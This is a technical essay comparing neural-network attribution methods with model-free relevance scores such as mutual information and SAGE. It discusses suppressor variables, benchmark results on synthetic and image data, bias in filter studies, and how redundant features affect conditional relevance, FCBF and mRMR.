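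Conditional filling-in can credit a feature that the network ignores, as Chen and colleagues found with body mass index. When A is missing from the undertrained network above, conditional filling-in uses C to guess it, so C receives a SAGE value of 0.118 bits. Marginal filling-in gives C zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two normally distributed features that have a correlation of 0.6, only one of which affects the outcome. For an exact model, the other feature would still get 18% of the explained variance. So conditional filling-in makes the theorem true, but it doesn't always measure what happens when someone changes a feature's value.

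Covert and colleagues also tested how well importance scores reflect the predictive value of groups of features. For each of five datasets, they retrained a model on each of 1,500 to 5,000 random feature subsets, then correlated the models' performance with the summed importance of the features in each subset. On the bank data, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.967 for scores from models trained on one feature at a time. On breast cancer data the one-feature scores did slightly better, 0.872 against 0.861, and on images of handwritten digits both were about 0.487. These results are encouraging for simple relevance scores, which also consider one feature at a time. But the test measured what new models could learn from each subset, so it is only indirect evidence about what the original models relied on.

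### A useful feature with a score of zero

A score can also fail when the network is optimal and no two features are redundant. Let Y and N be independent fair bits, and suppose the network receives two features:

$$X_1 = Y + N, \qquad X_2 = N.$$

$X_2$ is pure noise, independent of the label, so its mutual information and symmetrical uncertainty are both zero. $X_1$ reveals Y when it is 0 or 2, but when it is 1, which happens half the time, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The mutual information between $X_1$ and Y is 0.5 bits, and their symmetrical uncertainty is 0.4.

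The best model computes $X_1 - X_2$, which always equals Y. Without $X_2$, the best model would be wrong in a quarter of cases. $X_2$ is therefore a suppressor, and a filter that scores features one at a time would discard it.

Covert and colleagues' equation still holds here. $X_2$ alone gives no information about Y, but it gives 0.5 bits once $X_1$ is known. The SAGE values are 0.75 for $X_1$ and 0.25 for $X_2$. The error comes from using a score for $X_2$ alone to judge a network that combines it with $X_1$.

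Suppressors are plausible in real data. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a model may need age to tell whether a reading is unusual. Clark and colleagues suggest that a watermark partly covering an animal in a photograph could also be a suppressor, even if it were equally common in both classes.

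The noise in the two features doesn't have to be identical. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyze a case in which $X_1$ is the label plus noise and $X_2$ is a second noise variable that has correlation $c$ with the first. If the standard deviations of the two noises are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the weights of the optimal linear model satisfy

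$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

The model therefore uses $X_2$ whenever the noises are correlated. If the correlation is 0.8 and the noise in $X_1$ is three times as large, $X_2$ gets 2.4 times the weight of $X_1$, the feature that carries the signal. But this ratio depends on the units. If the analyst first rescales both features to have the same variance, the suppressor $X_2$ always gets the smaller weight.

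Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that common attribution methods give for this model. Gradients, integrated gradients, permutation importance, and both marginal and conditional Shapley values all give $X_2$ some importance when the noises are correlated. A method called Pattern gives it none, because it scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, and the optimal output is uncorrelated with $X_2$.

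### Should an explanation credit a suppressor?

Haufe and colleagues consider it a serious defect that so many methods assign importance to suppressors. They defend the statistical association property, which requires a method to give nonzero importance only to features that are statistically associated with the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues for the same requirement and distinguishes it from the question of what influences a model's decision.

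Their case rests on how people use explanations. A doctor who learns that age is important to a model may conclude that age is a risk factor, or may distrust a good model because they know age is irrelevant. In hiring, a model may give weight to an applicant's sex because sex predicts the outcome in the training data, or because the model is removing a sex-related difference from another feature. An importance score does not distinguish between these two reasons. The concern goes back to brain research. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues point out in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where a function originates. Relying on a large weight would be dangerous if the region only helps to cancel noise.

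Haufe and colleagues also reject the usual check on attributions, which is to remove a feature and see whether performance falls. Removing $X_2$ makes predictions worse, so the test supports crediting it. They take this to show that the test has the same fault as the attribution methods. Someone who wants to know what the network relies on could reply that the test's result is correct.

Much of this disagreement is about what it means to change $X_2$. If N changes in the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$ change together and the network's output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues therefore question whether the network "uses" $X_2$ at all. But if someone changes the $X_2$ input and leaves $X_1$ alone, the output changes. For example, if the instrument that records $X_2$ breaks and always reads zero, the network will output Y + N, and whoever maintains the network needs to know that it depends on that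 instrument. Likewise, two patients with the same blood pressure but different ages may get different predictions, and an explanation that gave age no importance would hide this.

*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) treats explaining associations in the data, explaining the model's behavior, and explaining causes as separate questions. Basu sees no contradiction when a variable is important to the model's output but irrelevant to the label.

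Researchers who all want to learn about the data still disagree about $X_2$. Reyero Lobo and colleagues are interested in scientific discovery and treat the model only as a stand-in for the process that generated the data. They require $X_2$ to have nonzero importance because it adds information once $X_1$ is known. Haufe and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they want importance to imply marginal relevance, whereas Reyero Lobo and colleagues want it to track conditional relevance.

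Interactions are the hardest case for the association property. In the exclusive-or example, a method with the property must give both bits a score of zero, because neither bit on its own is associated with the label. This fits poorly with one of the uses that Haufe and colleagues discuss, which is finding unknown combinations of genes that contribute to a disease. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only a linear model and that the importance of interacting features still needs a clear definition.

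*cc-Shapley* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It accepts that one-feature scores avoid crediting irrelevant features, which matters for debugging and discovery, but considers them insufficient because interactions can create information that no single feature has. It explains suppression as a form of collider bias, in which two independent causes become associated after conditioning on their common effect. Y and N both affect $X_1$ and are unrelated overall, but among examples where $X_1$ is 1, Y must be 0 if N is 1. On this view, an analyst needs to know the causal structure to interpret the importance of $X_2$.

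Haufe and colleagues concede that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve developers, doctors and regulators alike. $X_2$ matters to the developer, so its symmetrical uncertainty of zero is misleading, but that zero is more useful to a doctor looking for signs of disease. Reporting both model-free scores for $X_2$, 0 bits alone and 0.5 bits given $X_1$, would give each of them the number they need.

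## Do attribution methods do better than model-free baselines?

In experiments, attribution methods often fail to beat scores computed from the data alone, even though they have access to the trained network. In the main benchmark on tabular data, a simple filter found the predictive features far more often than integrated gradients on three of five tasks, and did clearly worse on one. On photographs, five attribution methods behaved much like an edge detector. Both results are real, but they are weaker evidence about whether attributions are faithful to a network than they first seem, because many of the networks in the tabular benchmark had learned almost nothing, and the networks in the photograph study may all have been responding to the feature in question.

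### Finding two features among two thousand

Passemiers and colleagues built five classification tasks in which they knew which features determined the label. Each task has 1,000 examples, half of them positive. In the ring task, every feature is a random number between 0 and 1, and an example is positive if the point given by its first two features lies inside a ring around the centre of the square. In the exclusive-or task, an example is positive if one of the first two features is above 0.5 and the other is below. Two larger tasks apply these rules to separate pairs of features, and an example is positive if it satisfies either rule. In one of these two tasks, an example is also positive if the sum of two further features, plus some noise, is high enough. In the fifth task, a graph of causes and effects generates the data. Seven features cause the label, and many others correlate with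 it only because they share a cause with it.

In the first four tasks, all the remaining features are random decoys, and the total number of features ranges from 2 to 2,048. Passemiers and colleagues trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 16 units, six times, each time holding out a different sixth of the data. They compared 20 methods. Ten were attribution methods applied to the same kind of network, and the others included filters, tree-based models and networks with built-in feature selection. If a task has two predictive features, a method's score is the share of them that it ranks in its top two, averaged over all runs.

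The best-performing filter was mRMR (minimum redundancy maximum relevance), which rewards relevance and penalizes overlap with features already chosen. A later journal version, *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2024), added plain mutual information and revised some of the figures. In the table below, the random column shows the average score of a random ranking. It is well above zero because any ranking is perfect when there are no decoys.

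| Task | Random ranking | Integrated gradients, 2023 | Integrated gradients, 2024 | mRMR, 2023 | Mutual information, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 18% | 24.2% | 30.3% | 100% | 92.6% |
| Exclusive-or | 18% | 53.0% | 56.8% | 12.5% | 18.2% |
| Ring + exclusive-or | 20% | 35.4% | 34.2% | 81.7% | 39.6% |
| Ring + exclusive-or + sum | 25% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 74.7% | 40.8% |
| Causal graph (seven causes) | – | 14.3% | 14.3% | 16.7% | 14.3% |

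The filters do well on the ring because each of its two features is informative on its own. An example is never positive if its first feature is within 0.03 of either end of the range. It is positive 80% of the time if the feature is about 0.27 or 0.73, and about 46% of the time if the feature is 0.5. The feature and the label therefore share roughly 0.13 bits of mutual information. mRMR sorted each feature into 20 bins, and with 1,000 rows a decoy would score about 0.014 bits on average, so the two ring features stand out even among 2,046 decoys.

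On exclusive-or, neither feature is informative alone, and mutual information scored exactly as a random ranking would. mRMR did slightly worse than random, but the difference probably means little because nearly all of the random average comes from a few runs with very few features.

The combined tasks are easier for filters than their names suggest. In the four-feature task, a filter that scores features one at a time can detect the two exclusive-or features, because the rule has a margin and an example doesn't satisfy it if either feature is close to 0.5. The chance of a positive label therefore rises from about 31% when one of these features is at 0.5 to about 61% when it is at either end of its range. If mRMR had detected neither feature, it could not have scored much more than 50%.

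It is less clear why plain mutual information scored only 39.6% on the same task. The features are independent, so mRMR has almost no overlap to penalize and the two filters should rank them similarly. The difference probably comes from the estimation method. Passemiers and colleagues computed mutual information with a software function that uses nearest neighbours by default, and those estimates can be noisier than ones from 20 bins. If that is the cause, the choice of estimator can change a filter baseline's score by 40 percentage points.

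On the causal graph, the scores of 14.3% and 16.7% are practically the same. With seven causes and six splits, the first means finding one cause in every split, and the second means finding one extra cause in one split. If all 81 features connected with the label count as correct, integrated gradients lead with 9.7% against 6.6%.

### The networks had not learned the ring

The ring result is weaker evidence against attribution methods than it appears. When the ring task had more than 32 features, every model except the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, performed close to chance. Even a faithful attribution will get a low score if the network has not learned the ring.

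Passemiers and colleagues point out in their discussion that a network that learns from accidental patterns relies on irrelevant features, so any method that explains the network will give those features importance. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method finds the features that matter in the data, not whether an attribution correctly measures how much the network relies on each feature.

The scores suggest that the networks were a large part of the problem. The ten attribution methods work in very different ways, yet in 2023 they all scored between 23.5% and 26.5% on the ring. One of them shuffles each feature and records how the output changes, which is close to the definition of reliance. It should have detected the ring features if the networks had relied on them, but it scored only 25.8%. The journal version used a much weaker penalty on large weights when training the networks,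 and integrated gradients rose from 24.2% to 30.3% on the ring while mRMR stayed at 100%. Other settings may have changed too, but retraining the networks should affect the attribution scores and not mRMR's, since mRMR doesn't use them.

A rough calculation supports this for exclusive-or. Passemiers and colleagues report that most methods got drastically worse on that task with 128 or more features. A method that ranked the features perfectly when there were 64 or fewer, and at random when there were more, would average 55%. Integrated gradients scored 53% in one version and 57% in the other. These scores are consistent with attributions being accurate whenever the network had learned the rule, though averages alone can't prove it.

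The same calculation works less well for the ring. A method that was perfect up to 32 features and random beyond that would average 46%, but no attribution method came close. Either the networks were already poor at the ring with 8 or 16 features, or the attributions misrepresented networks that had partly learned it. We can't tell which from the averages.

The networks failed because, with 1,000 examples and many features, a network can fit the training labels by accident. In a separate experiment, Passemiers and colleagues gave their network only decoys and trained it without early stopping. With 64 features, it could already fit all 1,000 meaningless labels. The network has about 1,300 adjustable weights at that size and about 33,000 with 2,048 features. Tuning the network's size, training method and other settings for up to 12 hours per dataset didn't help much when there were many decoys.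 The best AUROC was 0.570 on the ring and 0.576 on exclusive-or, where 0.5 is chance.

So an analyst with 1,000 rows and hundreds of features who wants to know which ones matter in the data has good reason to use a filter or a random forest rather than explain a neural network. The random forest ranked both ring features highest even among 2,048 features, although its predictions also got worse as decoys were added. But an analyst who wants to know what their badly trained network relies on can't use the filter, despite its perfect score, because it would pick out the two features that the network failed to learn.

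### What happens with real data and better networks

The filter's advantage shrank on real data. The journal version includes 11 real datasets whose truly relevant features are unknown, so Passemiers and colleagues trained a random forest on each method's top-ranked features and ranked the methods by how well the forest predicted. The random forest's own selection had the best average rank, 6.3 out of 21. Multiplying each input by its gradient came third with 7.5, mutual information had 9.8, integrated gradients had 10.7, and mRMR was third from last with 14.4.

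mRMR's poor rank is partly a matter of time limits, since it ran for more than three days on two of the datasets and got the lowest rank on both. And on most datasets the choice of method hardly mattered. On one of them, all 21 methods scored either 0.994 or 0.995, so tiny gaps decided the ranks. A dataset called Madelon was an exception. It has only 20 relevant features, and the forest scored 0.83 with the features that mutual information chose, compared with at most 0.65 for any attribution method. Overall, mutual information had a better average rank than seven of the ten attribution methods.

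Other benchmarks give more direct evidence that attributions improve as networks become more accurate. Shi, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *ChaosMining*, pasted small photographs of objects onto much larger backgrounds and trained eight kinds of network to name the object. They drew a box around the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest and measured its overlap with the object's true location, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). Two of the networks never learned the task and were right 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes. With backgrounds of random noise, plain gradients on these networks had an overlap of 0.021. The object covers 2% of the picture, so a box around the whole picture would score about the same. DenseNet, which was right 83% of the time, had an overlap of 0.74.

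Accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences in overlap, however. One transformer network was right 48% of the time on noise backgrounds and 53% on photographs of flowers, but its overlap for plain gradients was 0.09 on noise and 0.67 on flowers. Shi and colleagues also tested tables of numbers with 100 irrelevant features and again found that attributions got better and worse along with the network's predictions.

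This benchmark also includes pictures in which the object's position varies, which relevance scores can't easily handle. DenseNet's accuracy on these was still 82%, and the overlap was 0.70. A relevance score gives each pixel position one number for the whole dataset. If the object can appear anywhere, each position carries a little information and none stands out, so the scores can't show where the object is in a particular picture. An attribution method can, because it explains one prediction at a time.

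*AGOP-IxG* (2026), one of the more recent benchmarks, deals with inaccurate networks by scoring attributions only on test examples that the network classified correctly. It uses tables with 5,000 examples and only 20 features. On a task in which five features determine the label through a linear rule, the networks were right 92.1% of the time. Excluding their mistakes is a clear improvement, but the benchmark still derives the correct attributions from the rule that generated the labels, and a network can reach the correct label while weighting the features differently from that rule.

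The opposite approach is to ignore the rule and test the network. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) trains models to predict bicycle rentals, house prices and wine quality. It ranks the features by attribution, replaces the top 20%, and measures how far the prediction moves. A larger change means that the attribution found features the model relies on. We could test a filter the same way, by ranking the features by mutual information, replacing the same number of them, and comparing the change in the prediction. For our purposes, this would be a fairer comparison than the ring, because a badly trained network would no longer count against the attribution method.

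### Edge detectors and retrained networks

For images, the usual model-free baseline has been an edge detector, which marks where brightness changes sharply and uses neither labels nor a network. Adebayo and colleagues made this comparison well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), where they pointed out that some attribution maps look convincing because they outline the objects in a picture, which an edge detector also does.

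Their main test replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. If a map describes what the network has learned, it should change when the trained weights are replaced. Maps from plain gradients changed, while maps from guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, stayed much the same. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which had no real relationship to the inputs. Failing these tests is strong evidence against a method, but passing them shows only that its maps depend on the weights somehow.

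Hooker and colleagues proposed a more demanding test in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They removed the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest from every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured how much accuracy fell. They retrained because the original network had never seen images with pixels blanked out. Several popular methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than removing pixels at random, but some variants that average over many noisy copies of an image did better.

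Remove-and-retrain has the same weakness as leave-one-out retraining because it measures the accuracy of a new network, which can use neighbouring pixels that carry the same information as the removed ones. The test therefore comes closer to measuring what information remains in the data, which a conditional relevance score also measures, than what the first network relied on.

### A watermark that attribution maps highlight regardless

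Clark and colleagues combined an edge detector with networks whose training they controlled. Besides the two training sets described earlier, with a watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats in one and on half of each in the other, they used a third set without watermarks. They trained five networks on each of five random splits of each set. The AUROC scores were:

| Training images | Tested on uneven watermarks | Tested on balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
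|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven watermarks | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced watermarks | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the networks in the first row had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog. To test whether attribution maps would reveal this, Clark and colleagues ran five methods on every test image, with and without the watermark. Two of the methods were integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients over random reference images to approximate Shapley values. The other three, deconvolution and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), pass a signal backwards through the network from output to pixels. For comparison, they used the raw brightness of the image and a Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours.

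Relative importance is the average importance of a pixel in the watermark area divided by the average over the whole image. It was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it wasn't, for all five methods and all three kinds of network. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in relative importance, depending on the method. It explained 39% for the Laplace filter and 51% for raw brightness. Whether the network had trained on uneven or balanced watermarks explained only 2% to 3%. This small difference was in the expected direction and, with so many images, statistically significant, but it would be useless to someone inspecting a map.

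A relevance score distinguishes these two training sets. In the uneven set, the watermark matches the class 80% of the time, just like feature C, so its presence carries 0.278 bits of information about the class. In the balanced set it carries none. An analyst who computed this number from the training data would correctly suspect that the first group of networks relies on the watermark and conclude that the second does not. But the analyst would first have to think of the watermark as a possible feature. Attribution maps don't require this, which is partly why they are popular for finding shortcuts. In a well-known case from 2019, an LRP map drew researchers' attention to a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses.

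Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly reflect how visually striking a part of the image is, largely regardless of the network. They have a good argument that the maps don't measure informativeness. If they did, a network trained on images with watermarks split unevenly between cats and dogs should give the watermark area high importance whether or not the watermark is there, because a missing watermark indicates a cat as strongly as a watermark indicates a dog. But the area's relative importance fell to about 1 when the watermark was missing.

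### Could the networks really be responding to the watermark?

Assigning high importance to the watermark is a mistake only if the network doesn't respond to it, and all of these networks probably did. This is easiest to check for the networks trained without watermarks. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half the images had watermarks, so the watermarks must have changed their outputs. These networks had no reason to learn to ignore watermarks, because they never saw any in training. Their AUROC fell further, to 0.85, when most of the watermarks were on dogs. This suggests that the watermark pushed the outputs slightly towards "cat", but the scores varied enough between networks that we shouldn't rely on the second drop.

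The balanced networks are harder to judge. Their AUROC was 0.89 on all three test sets. If the watermark had consistently pushed their outputs towards one class, their AUROC would have been higher or lower on the uneven set than on the balanced one. So they don't seem to use the watermark as evidence for either animal. But the watermark is translucent, and when it covers part of the animal, a good network has to infer what is underneath. That would make the watermark a suppressor, like the noise feature $X_2$ in the previous section. Like the network that computed $X_1 - X_2$, a balanced network might be unaffected by the whole watermark and still be sensitive to individual pixels within it.

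Clark and colleagues expected suppression to produce higher importance in the balanced networks than in those trained without watermarks. They found the opposite and took this as evidence against suppression. But the comparison assumes that the networks trained without watermarks are a neutral reference, and the fall in their AUROC shows that they aren't. All three groups may be responding to the watermark: the balanced networks because it hides part of the picture, those trained without watermarks because it is unfamiliar, and the third group because it indicates a dog.

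The study therefore lacks a network that is known to ignore the watermark. Cutting a network's connections from that area of the image would create one. Integrated gradients would then give the area exactly zero importance, because changing those pixels could not change the output, while the Laplace filter would still highlight the watermark. So the attributions can't be completely independent of the network, even if they were nearly the same for the networks in this study.

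This doesn't make the maps reliable for someone looking for shortcuts. Balancing the watermarks in the test set lowered the first group of networks' AUROC by 0.13 and didn't change the second group's, yet the two groups' maps gave the watermark nearly the same importance. An auditor needs to see that difference in reliance. Clark and colleagues may have hidden some of it by taking absolute values, because a watermark that pushes the output towards "dog" in every image then counts the same as one that pushes it in varying directions. A more direct test would be to add the watermark to each image, record how much the network's output changes, and check whether the maps assign the watermark more importance where the change is larger.

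Their experiment with inverted colours raises more doubts about attribution methods. They stored the same pictures with 0 for white and 1 for black, instead of the reverse, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate. But the watermark now lowered relative importance instead of raising it for Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP in all three groups of networks, and for integrated gradients in two of the groups. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the watermark more importance.

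The explanation is probably that integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and its reference value. When the reference is zero, as it usually is, this multiplier is large for bright pixels under the first encoding and small under the second. Although the two maps could be said to answer different questions, because one compares the picture with a black image and the other with a white one, few people who use the maps know about either comparison, and the choice of file format shouldn't decide whether a watermark looks important.

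Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the brightness of whole pictures. They used 15,000 images each of animals and vehicles. In one training set, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In another, they darkened and lightened pictures equally often for each class, and in a third they left the brightness unchanged. Networks trained on the first set had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar images but only 0.64 when brightness no longer depended on the class, so they had learned to rely on brightness. Four of the five attribution methods gave brightness more importance in lighter pictures and less in darker ones, whichever set the network had trained on.

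Deconvolution was the exception, and behaved as an auditor would want. It gave extra importance to brightness in both darkened and lightened pictures when the network had learned the shortcut, and showed no noticeable change when it hadn't. But it had failed to separate the networks in the watermark study, so its success here is not a good reason to trust it on a new problem. All these results also come only from standard convolutional networks, with each attribution method at its default settings.

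### Filter studies have their own biases

Filters can serve as a minimum standard for attribution methods only if their own reputation is reliable. In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) examined 28 filter studies published between 1994 and 2025, most of which introduced a new method. They calculated each study's win rate, the percentage of datasets on which the new method beat every competitor in the study. The average win rate was 78% overall, 100% for studies before 2010, 75.7% for those in the 2010s and 68.5% for those in the 2020s.

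Over the same period, the tests got harder. The average number of datasets rose from 3.4 to 11.0, and the average number of competitors from 2.6 to 7.7. In the sample, Battiti's 1994 paper has a perfect win rate on two datasets against two competitors, and the 2005 paper on mRMR has a perfect win rate on four datasets against one competitor. Together, the numbers of datasets, competitors and new methods explain 33% of the variance in win rates, although with three variables and only about 25 usable studies, we would expect to explain around 12% by chance.

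These patterns could arise with or without researchers picking favourable datasets. A method wins only if it beats every competitor, so adding competitors lowers the win rate even if every researcher is honest. Ebiele and colleagues also note that improving on existing methods gets harder as a field matures. They chose the studies by hand, starting from reviews they already knew, and when a study reported several configurations, they used the one most favourable to the new method.

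Ebiele and colleagues' most practical finding is that only 6 of the 28 studies reported how well a classifier does with all the features, the obvious baseline for judging whether selecting features helped. They write that most new filters beat their competitors but can't beat the full set of features, but their own figures don support a claim that strong. In those six studies, the new methods beat the full set on 74% of datasets on average, compared with the 85% on which the studies report beating all competing methods.

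They recommend that every study include the full set of features and the simplest filter, which scores each feature separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Comparisons between filters and attribution methods need similar safeguards, because the choice of task can determine which method does better. For example, mRMR beat integrated gradients by 76 percentage points on the ring but lost by 40 on exclusive-or.

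## What do relevance scores report when features are redundant?

In four of Passemiers and colleagues' five tasks, the features were independent random numbers, so no two of them carried the same information. Real tables are rarely like that. They often hold the same quantity in two units, or several measurements of one underlying thing. The running example includes an extreme case: feature B, the exact copy of A. With B in the table, the scores are:

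| Feature | Symmetrical uncertainty with Y | Information about Y given the other two features (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.531 | 0 |
| B | 0.531 | 0 |
| C | 0.278 | 0.105 |

The two columns rank the features in opposite orders, and both are correct. The first measures how much a feature alone tells us about Y, regardless of the other features. The second measures how much information about Y we would lose by removing that feature and keeping the others. Removing A loses no information, because B still gives A's value.

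Neither column adds up to the 0.636 bits that A, B and C together provide about Y, which is exactly what A and C provide without B. The first column adds up to 1.340 bits, more than the 1 bit of uncertainty in Y, and the second adds up to only 0.105. Deleting both A and B would lose 0.358 bits, because C alone provides 0.278, but a score that removes one feature at a time doesn't measure that loss.

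The two scores can pick out entirely different features. *A review of feature selection methods based on mutual information* (Vergara and Estévez, 2013) describes a label that is 1 if $x_1$ is 1 or if $x_2$ and $x_3$ differ, with $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ independent fair bits. A fourth feature, $x_4$, is a copy of $x_1$. Alone, $x_1$ and $x_4$ each give 0.311 bits of information about the label, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ give none. Given all the other features, $x_1$ and $x_4$ give none, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ each give 0.5 bits.

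### When the copy is imperfect

Exact copies are easy to find and delete. Suppose instead that B is a noisy copy of A that flips A's value at random in some share of the examples.

| Share of examples in which B differs from A | Information from B alone (bits) | Information from A given B and C (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.531 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.506 | 0.018 |
| 5% | 0.416 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 0.320 | 0.147 |
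| 20% | 0.173 | 0.245 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.358 |

A's conditional score rises as B becomes a less accurate copy of A. It passes C's score of 0.105 when B differs from A in about 7% of examples, and reaches 0.358, its value with no copy present, when B is pure noise. A itself is the same in every row. Adding or deleting a column in a dataset can therefore change the conditional scores of features that were left unchanged.

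B's conditional score stays at zero in every row, even when B isn't an exact duplicate of A, because B contains nothing about Y that A doesn't. At 10% noise, B on its own scores higher than C (0.320 against 0.278) but adds nothing once A is known.

The outcome is different if B has errors of its own. Suppose A and B are two instruments that measure the same thing, each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each reading then adds information to the other. Given the remaining features, A and B contribute 0.168 bits each and C contributes 0.062, so the conditional ranking agrees with the ranking by symmetrical uncertainty. The conditional score therefore depends on how much the features' errors overlap.

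### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

A framework called partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, describes this overlap directly. Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, apply it to choosing features. The framework splits the information that two features $X$ and $Z$ give about Y into four parts: what only $X$ provides, what only $Z$ provides, what either provides (redundant), and what they provide only in combination (synergistic). The familiar scores are sums of these parts:

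$$I(X;Y) = \text{unique}_X + \text{redundant}$$

$$I(X;Y|Z) = \text{unique}_X + \text{synergistic}$$

The mutual information between a feature and the target includes redundant information but not synergistic information, while conditional mutual information given the other features does the reverse. Wollstadt and colleagues define a feature's relevance as its unique plus its synergistic information, so they recommend conditional mutual information for feature selection.

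Neither A nor its exact copy adds anything to the other. If no part of the split can be negative, the unique and synergistic parts are therefore zero, and all 0.531 bits are redundant.

The split is ambiguous for A and C because it has four unknown parts but only three independent known quantities, the information from A, from C, and from both together. If $r$ is the redundant part, then A's unique part is 0.531 − $r$, C's is 0.278 − $r$, and the synergistic part is $r$ − 0.173. Any $r$ from 0.173 to 0.278 keeps all the parts non-negative. C has 0.105 bits of unique information and there is no synergy when $r$ is 0.173, while C has no unique information and there are 0.105 bits of synergy when $r$ is 0.278.

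There are reasonable arguments for both ends. C's mistakes are independent of A's, which suggests that C carries unique information. But flipping A at random in one example out of eight would also produce a feature that matches Y 80% of the time, as C does. On that view, C's information is a weaker version of A's, and any gain from having both must come from combining them. Further measurement of the data can't settle this. The answer depends on how redundancy, or one of the other parts, is defined, and researchers have proposed many definitions.

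Wollstadt and colleagues describe the problem as well understood, with solutions available, but those solutions differ even on basic requirements. For example, Williams and Beer required every part to be non-negative, while Wollstadt and colleagues note that some newer versions do not. The number of parts also grows quickly with the number of features. In *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) count 20 terms for three features and consider the full decomposition impractical for real datasets.

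### Strong relevance, weak relevance and Markov blankets

John and colleagues distinguish strong from weak relevance without settling how to measure the parts. Brown and colleagues restate the distinction in terms of mutual information. A strongly relevant feature, such as C, has a conditional score above zero given all the other features, while a weakly relevant one, such as A or B, has a score of zero given all the others but above zero given some smaller set of them.

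Keeping only the strongly relevant features would be a mistake. Vergara and Estévez point out that this rule discards both copies of a duplicated feature. Applied to A, B and C, it would keep only C, the weakest predictor of the three. Brown and colleagues note that if every feature in a dataset has an exact duplicate, none is strongly relevant, and the rule would discard them all. Weak relevance is also hard to rule out in practice, because doing so means checking every combination of the other features, and 30 other features have more than a billion combinations.

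Yu and Liu (2004), in *Efficient Feature Selection via Analysis of Relevance and Redundancy*, argue that feature selection needs a separate analysis of redundancy in addition to relevance. They divide weakly relevant features into redundant and non-redundant ones, and aim to keep the non-redundant ones along with all the strongly relevant features.

Their test for redundancy uses a Markov blanket. A set of features is a Markov blanket for feature $X$ if, once the values in the set are known, $X$ gives no further information about the label or any other feature. If B is an exact copy of A, each is a Markov blanket for the other. Deleting every feature that has a blanket in a single step would therefore remove both, so features have to be deleted one at a time. Once B is deleted, A no longer has a blanket and is kept. If B is a noisy copy, only B has a blanket, so the order of deletion doesn't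 matter.

A Markov blanket for the label is a set of features that leaves nothing more to learn about the label from the rest. An algorithm called IAMB searches for one by adding the feature with the highest conditional score at each step and later removing any whose conditional score has fallen to about zero. Brown and colleagues cite a proof that it finds the only such blanket, which consists of exactly the strongly relevant features. The proof assumes that a graph of dependencies between the variables accounts for every independence in the data, and exact copies violate this assumption. In the running example, {A, C} and {B, C} are both minimal blankets for Y, but only C is strongly relevant.

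### Filters that remove duplicates

Yu and Liu's fast correlation-based filter, FCBF, replaces the search for Markov blankets with comparisons between pairs of features. It works in three steps:

1. Compute each feature's symmetrical uncertainty with the label, discard those below a threshold, and sort the rest from highest to lowest.
2. Take the top feature. Remove every lower feature whose symmetrical uncertainty with the top feature is at least as high as with the label.
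3. Move to the next surviving feature and repeat until none is left.

A and B tie for first place, so suppose FCBF ranks A first because its column is further to the left. B's symmetrical uncertainty with A is 1, which is higher than its 0.531 with Y, so FCBF removes B. C's symmetrical uncertainty with A is 0.173, lower than its 0.278 with Y, so C stays. FCBF therefore returns A and C, but it would return B and C if B's column came first.

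For features like these, which are 0 or 1 equally often, the rule in step 2 removes a feature if it agrees with a better one at least as often as it agrees with the label. The rule is sensible but can discard useful information. Suppose A and B are each right 90% of the time and are wrong together in 5.5% of examples. They then agree with each other 91% of the time, so FCBF removes one of them, even though it would have added 0.079 bits of information about the label beyond what the other provides.

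The filter mRMR instead subtracts redundancy from relevance. Once it has selected a set $S$ of features, it scores each remaining candidate $X_k$ by

$$J(X_k) = I(X_k;Y) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{X_j \in S} I(X_k;X_j).$$

If mRMR selects A first, C scores 0.278 − 0.173 = 0.105 and B scores 0.531 − 1 = −0.469, so mRMR selects C next. C's score equals its true conditional information, but B's score is too low, since conditional information is never negative. It is too low because the formula subtracts all of B's overlap with A, including 0.469 bits that come from random errors the two share and have nothing to do with Y.

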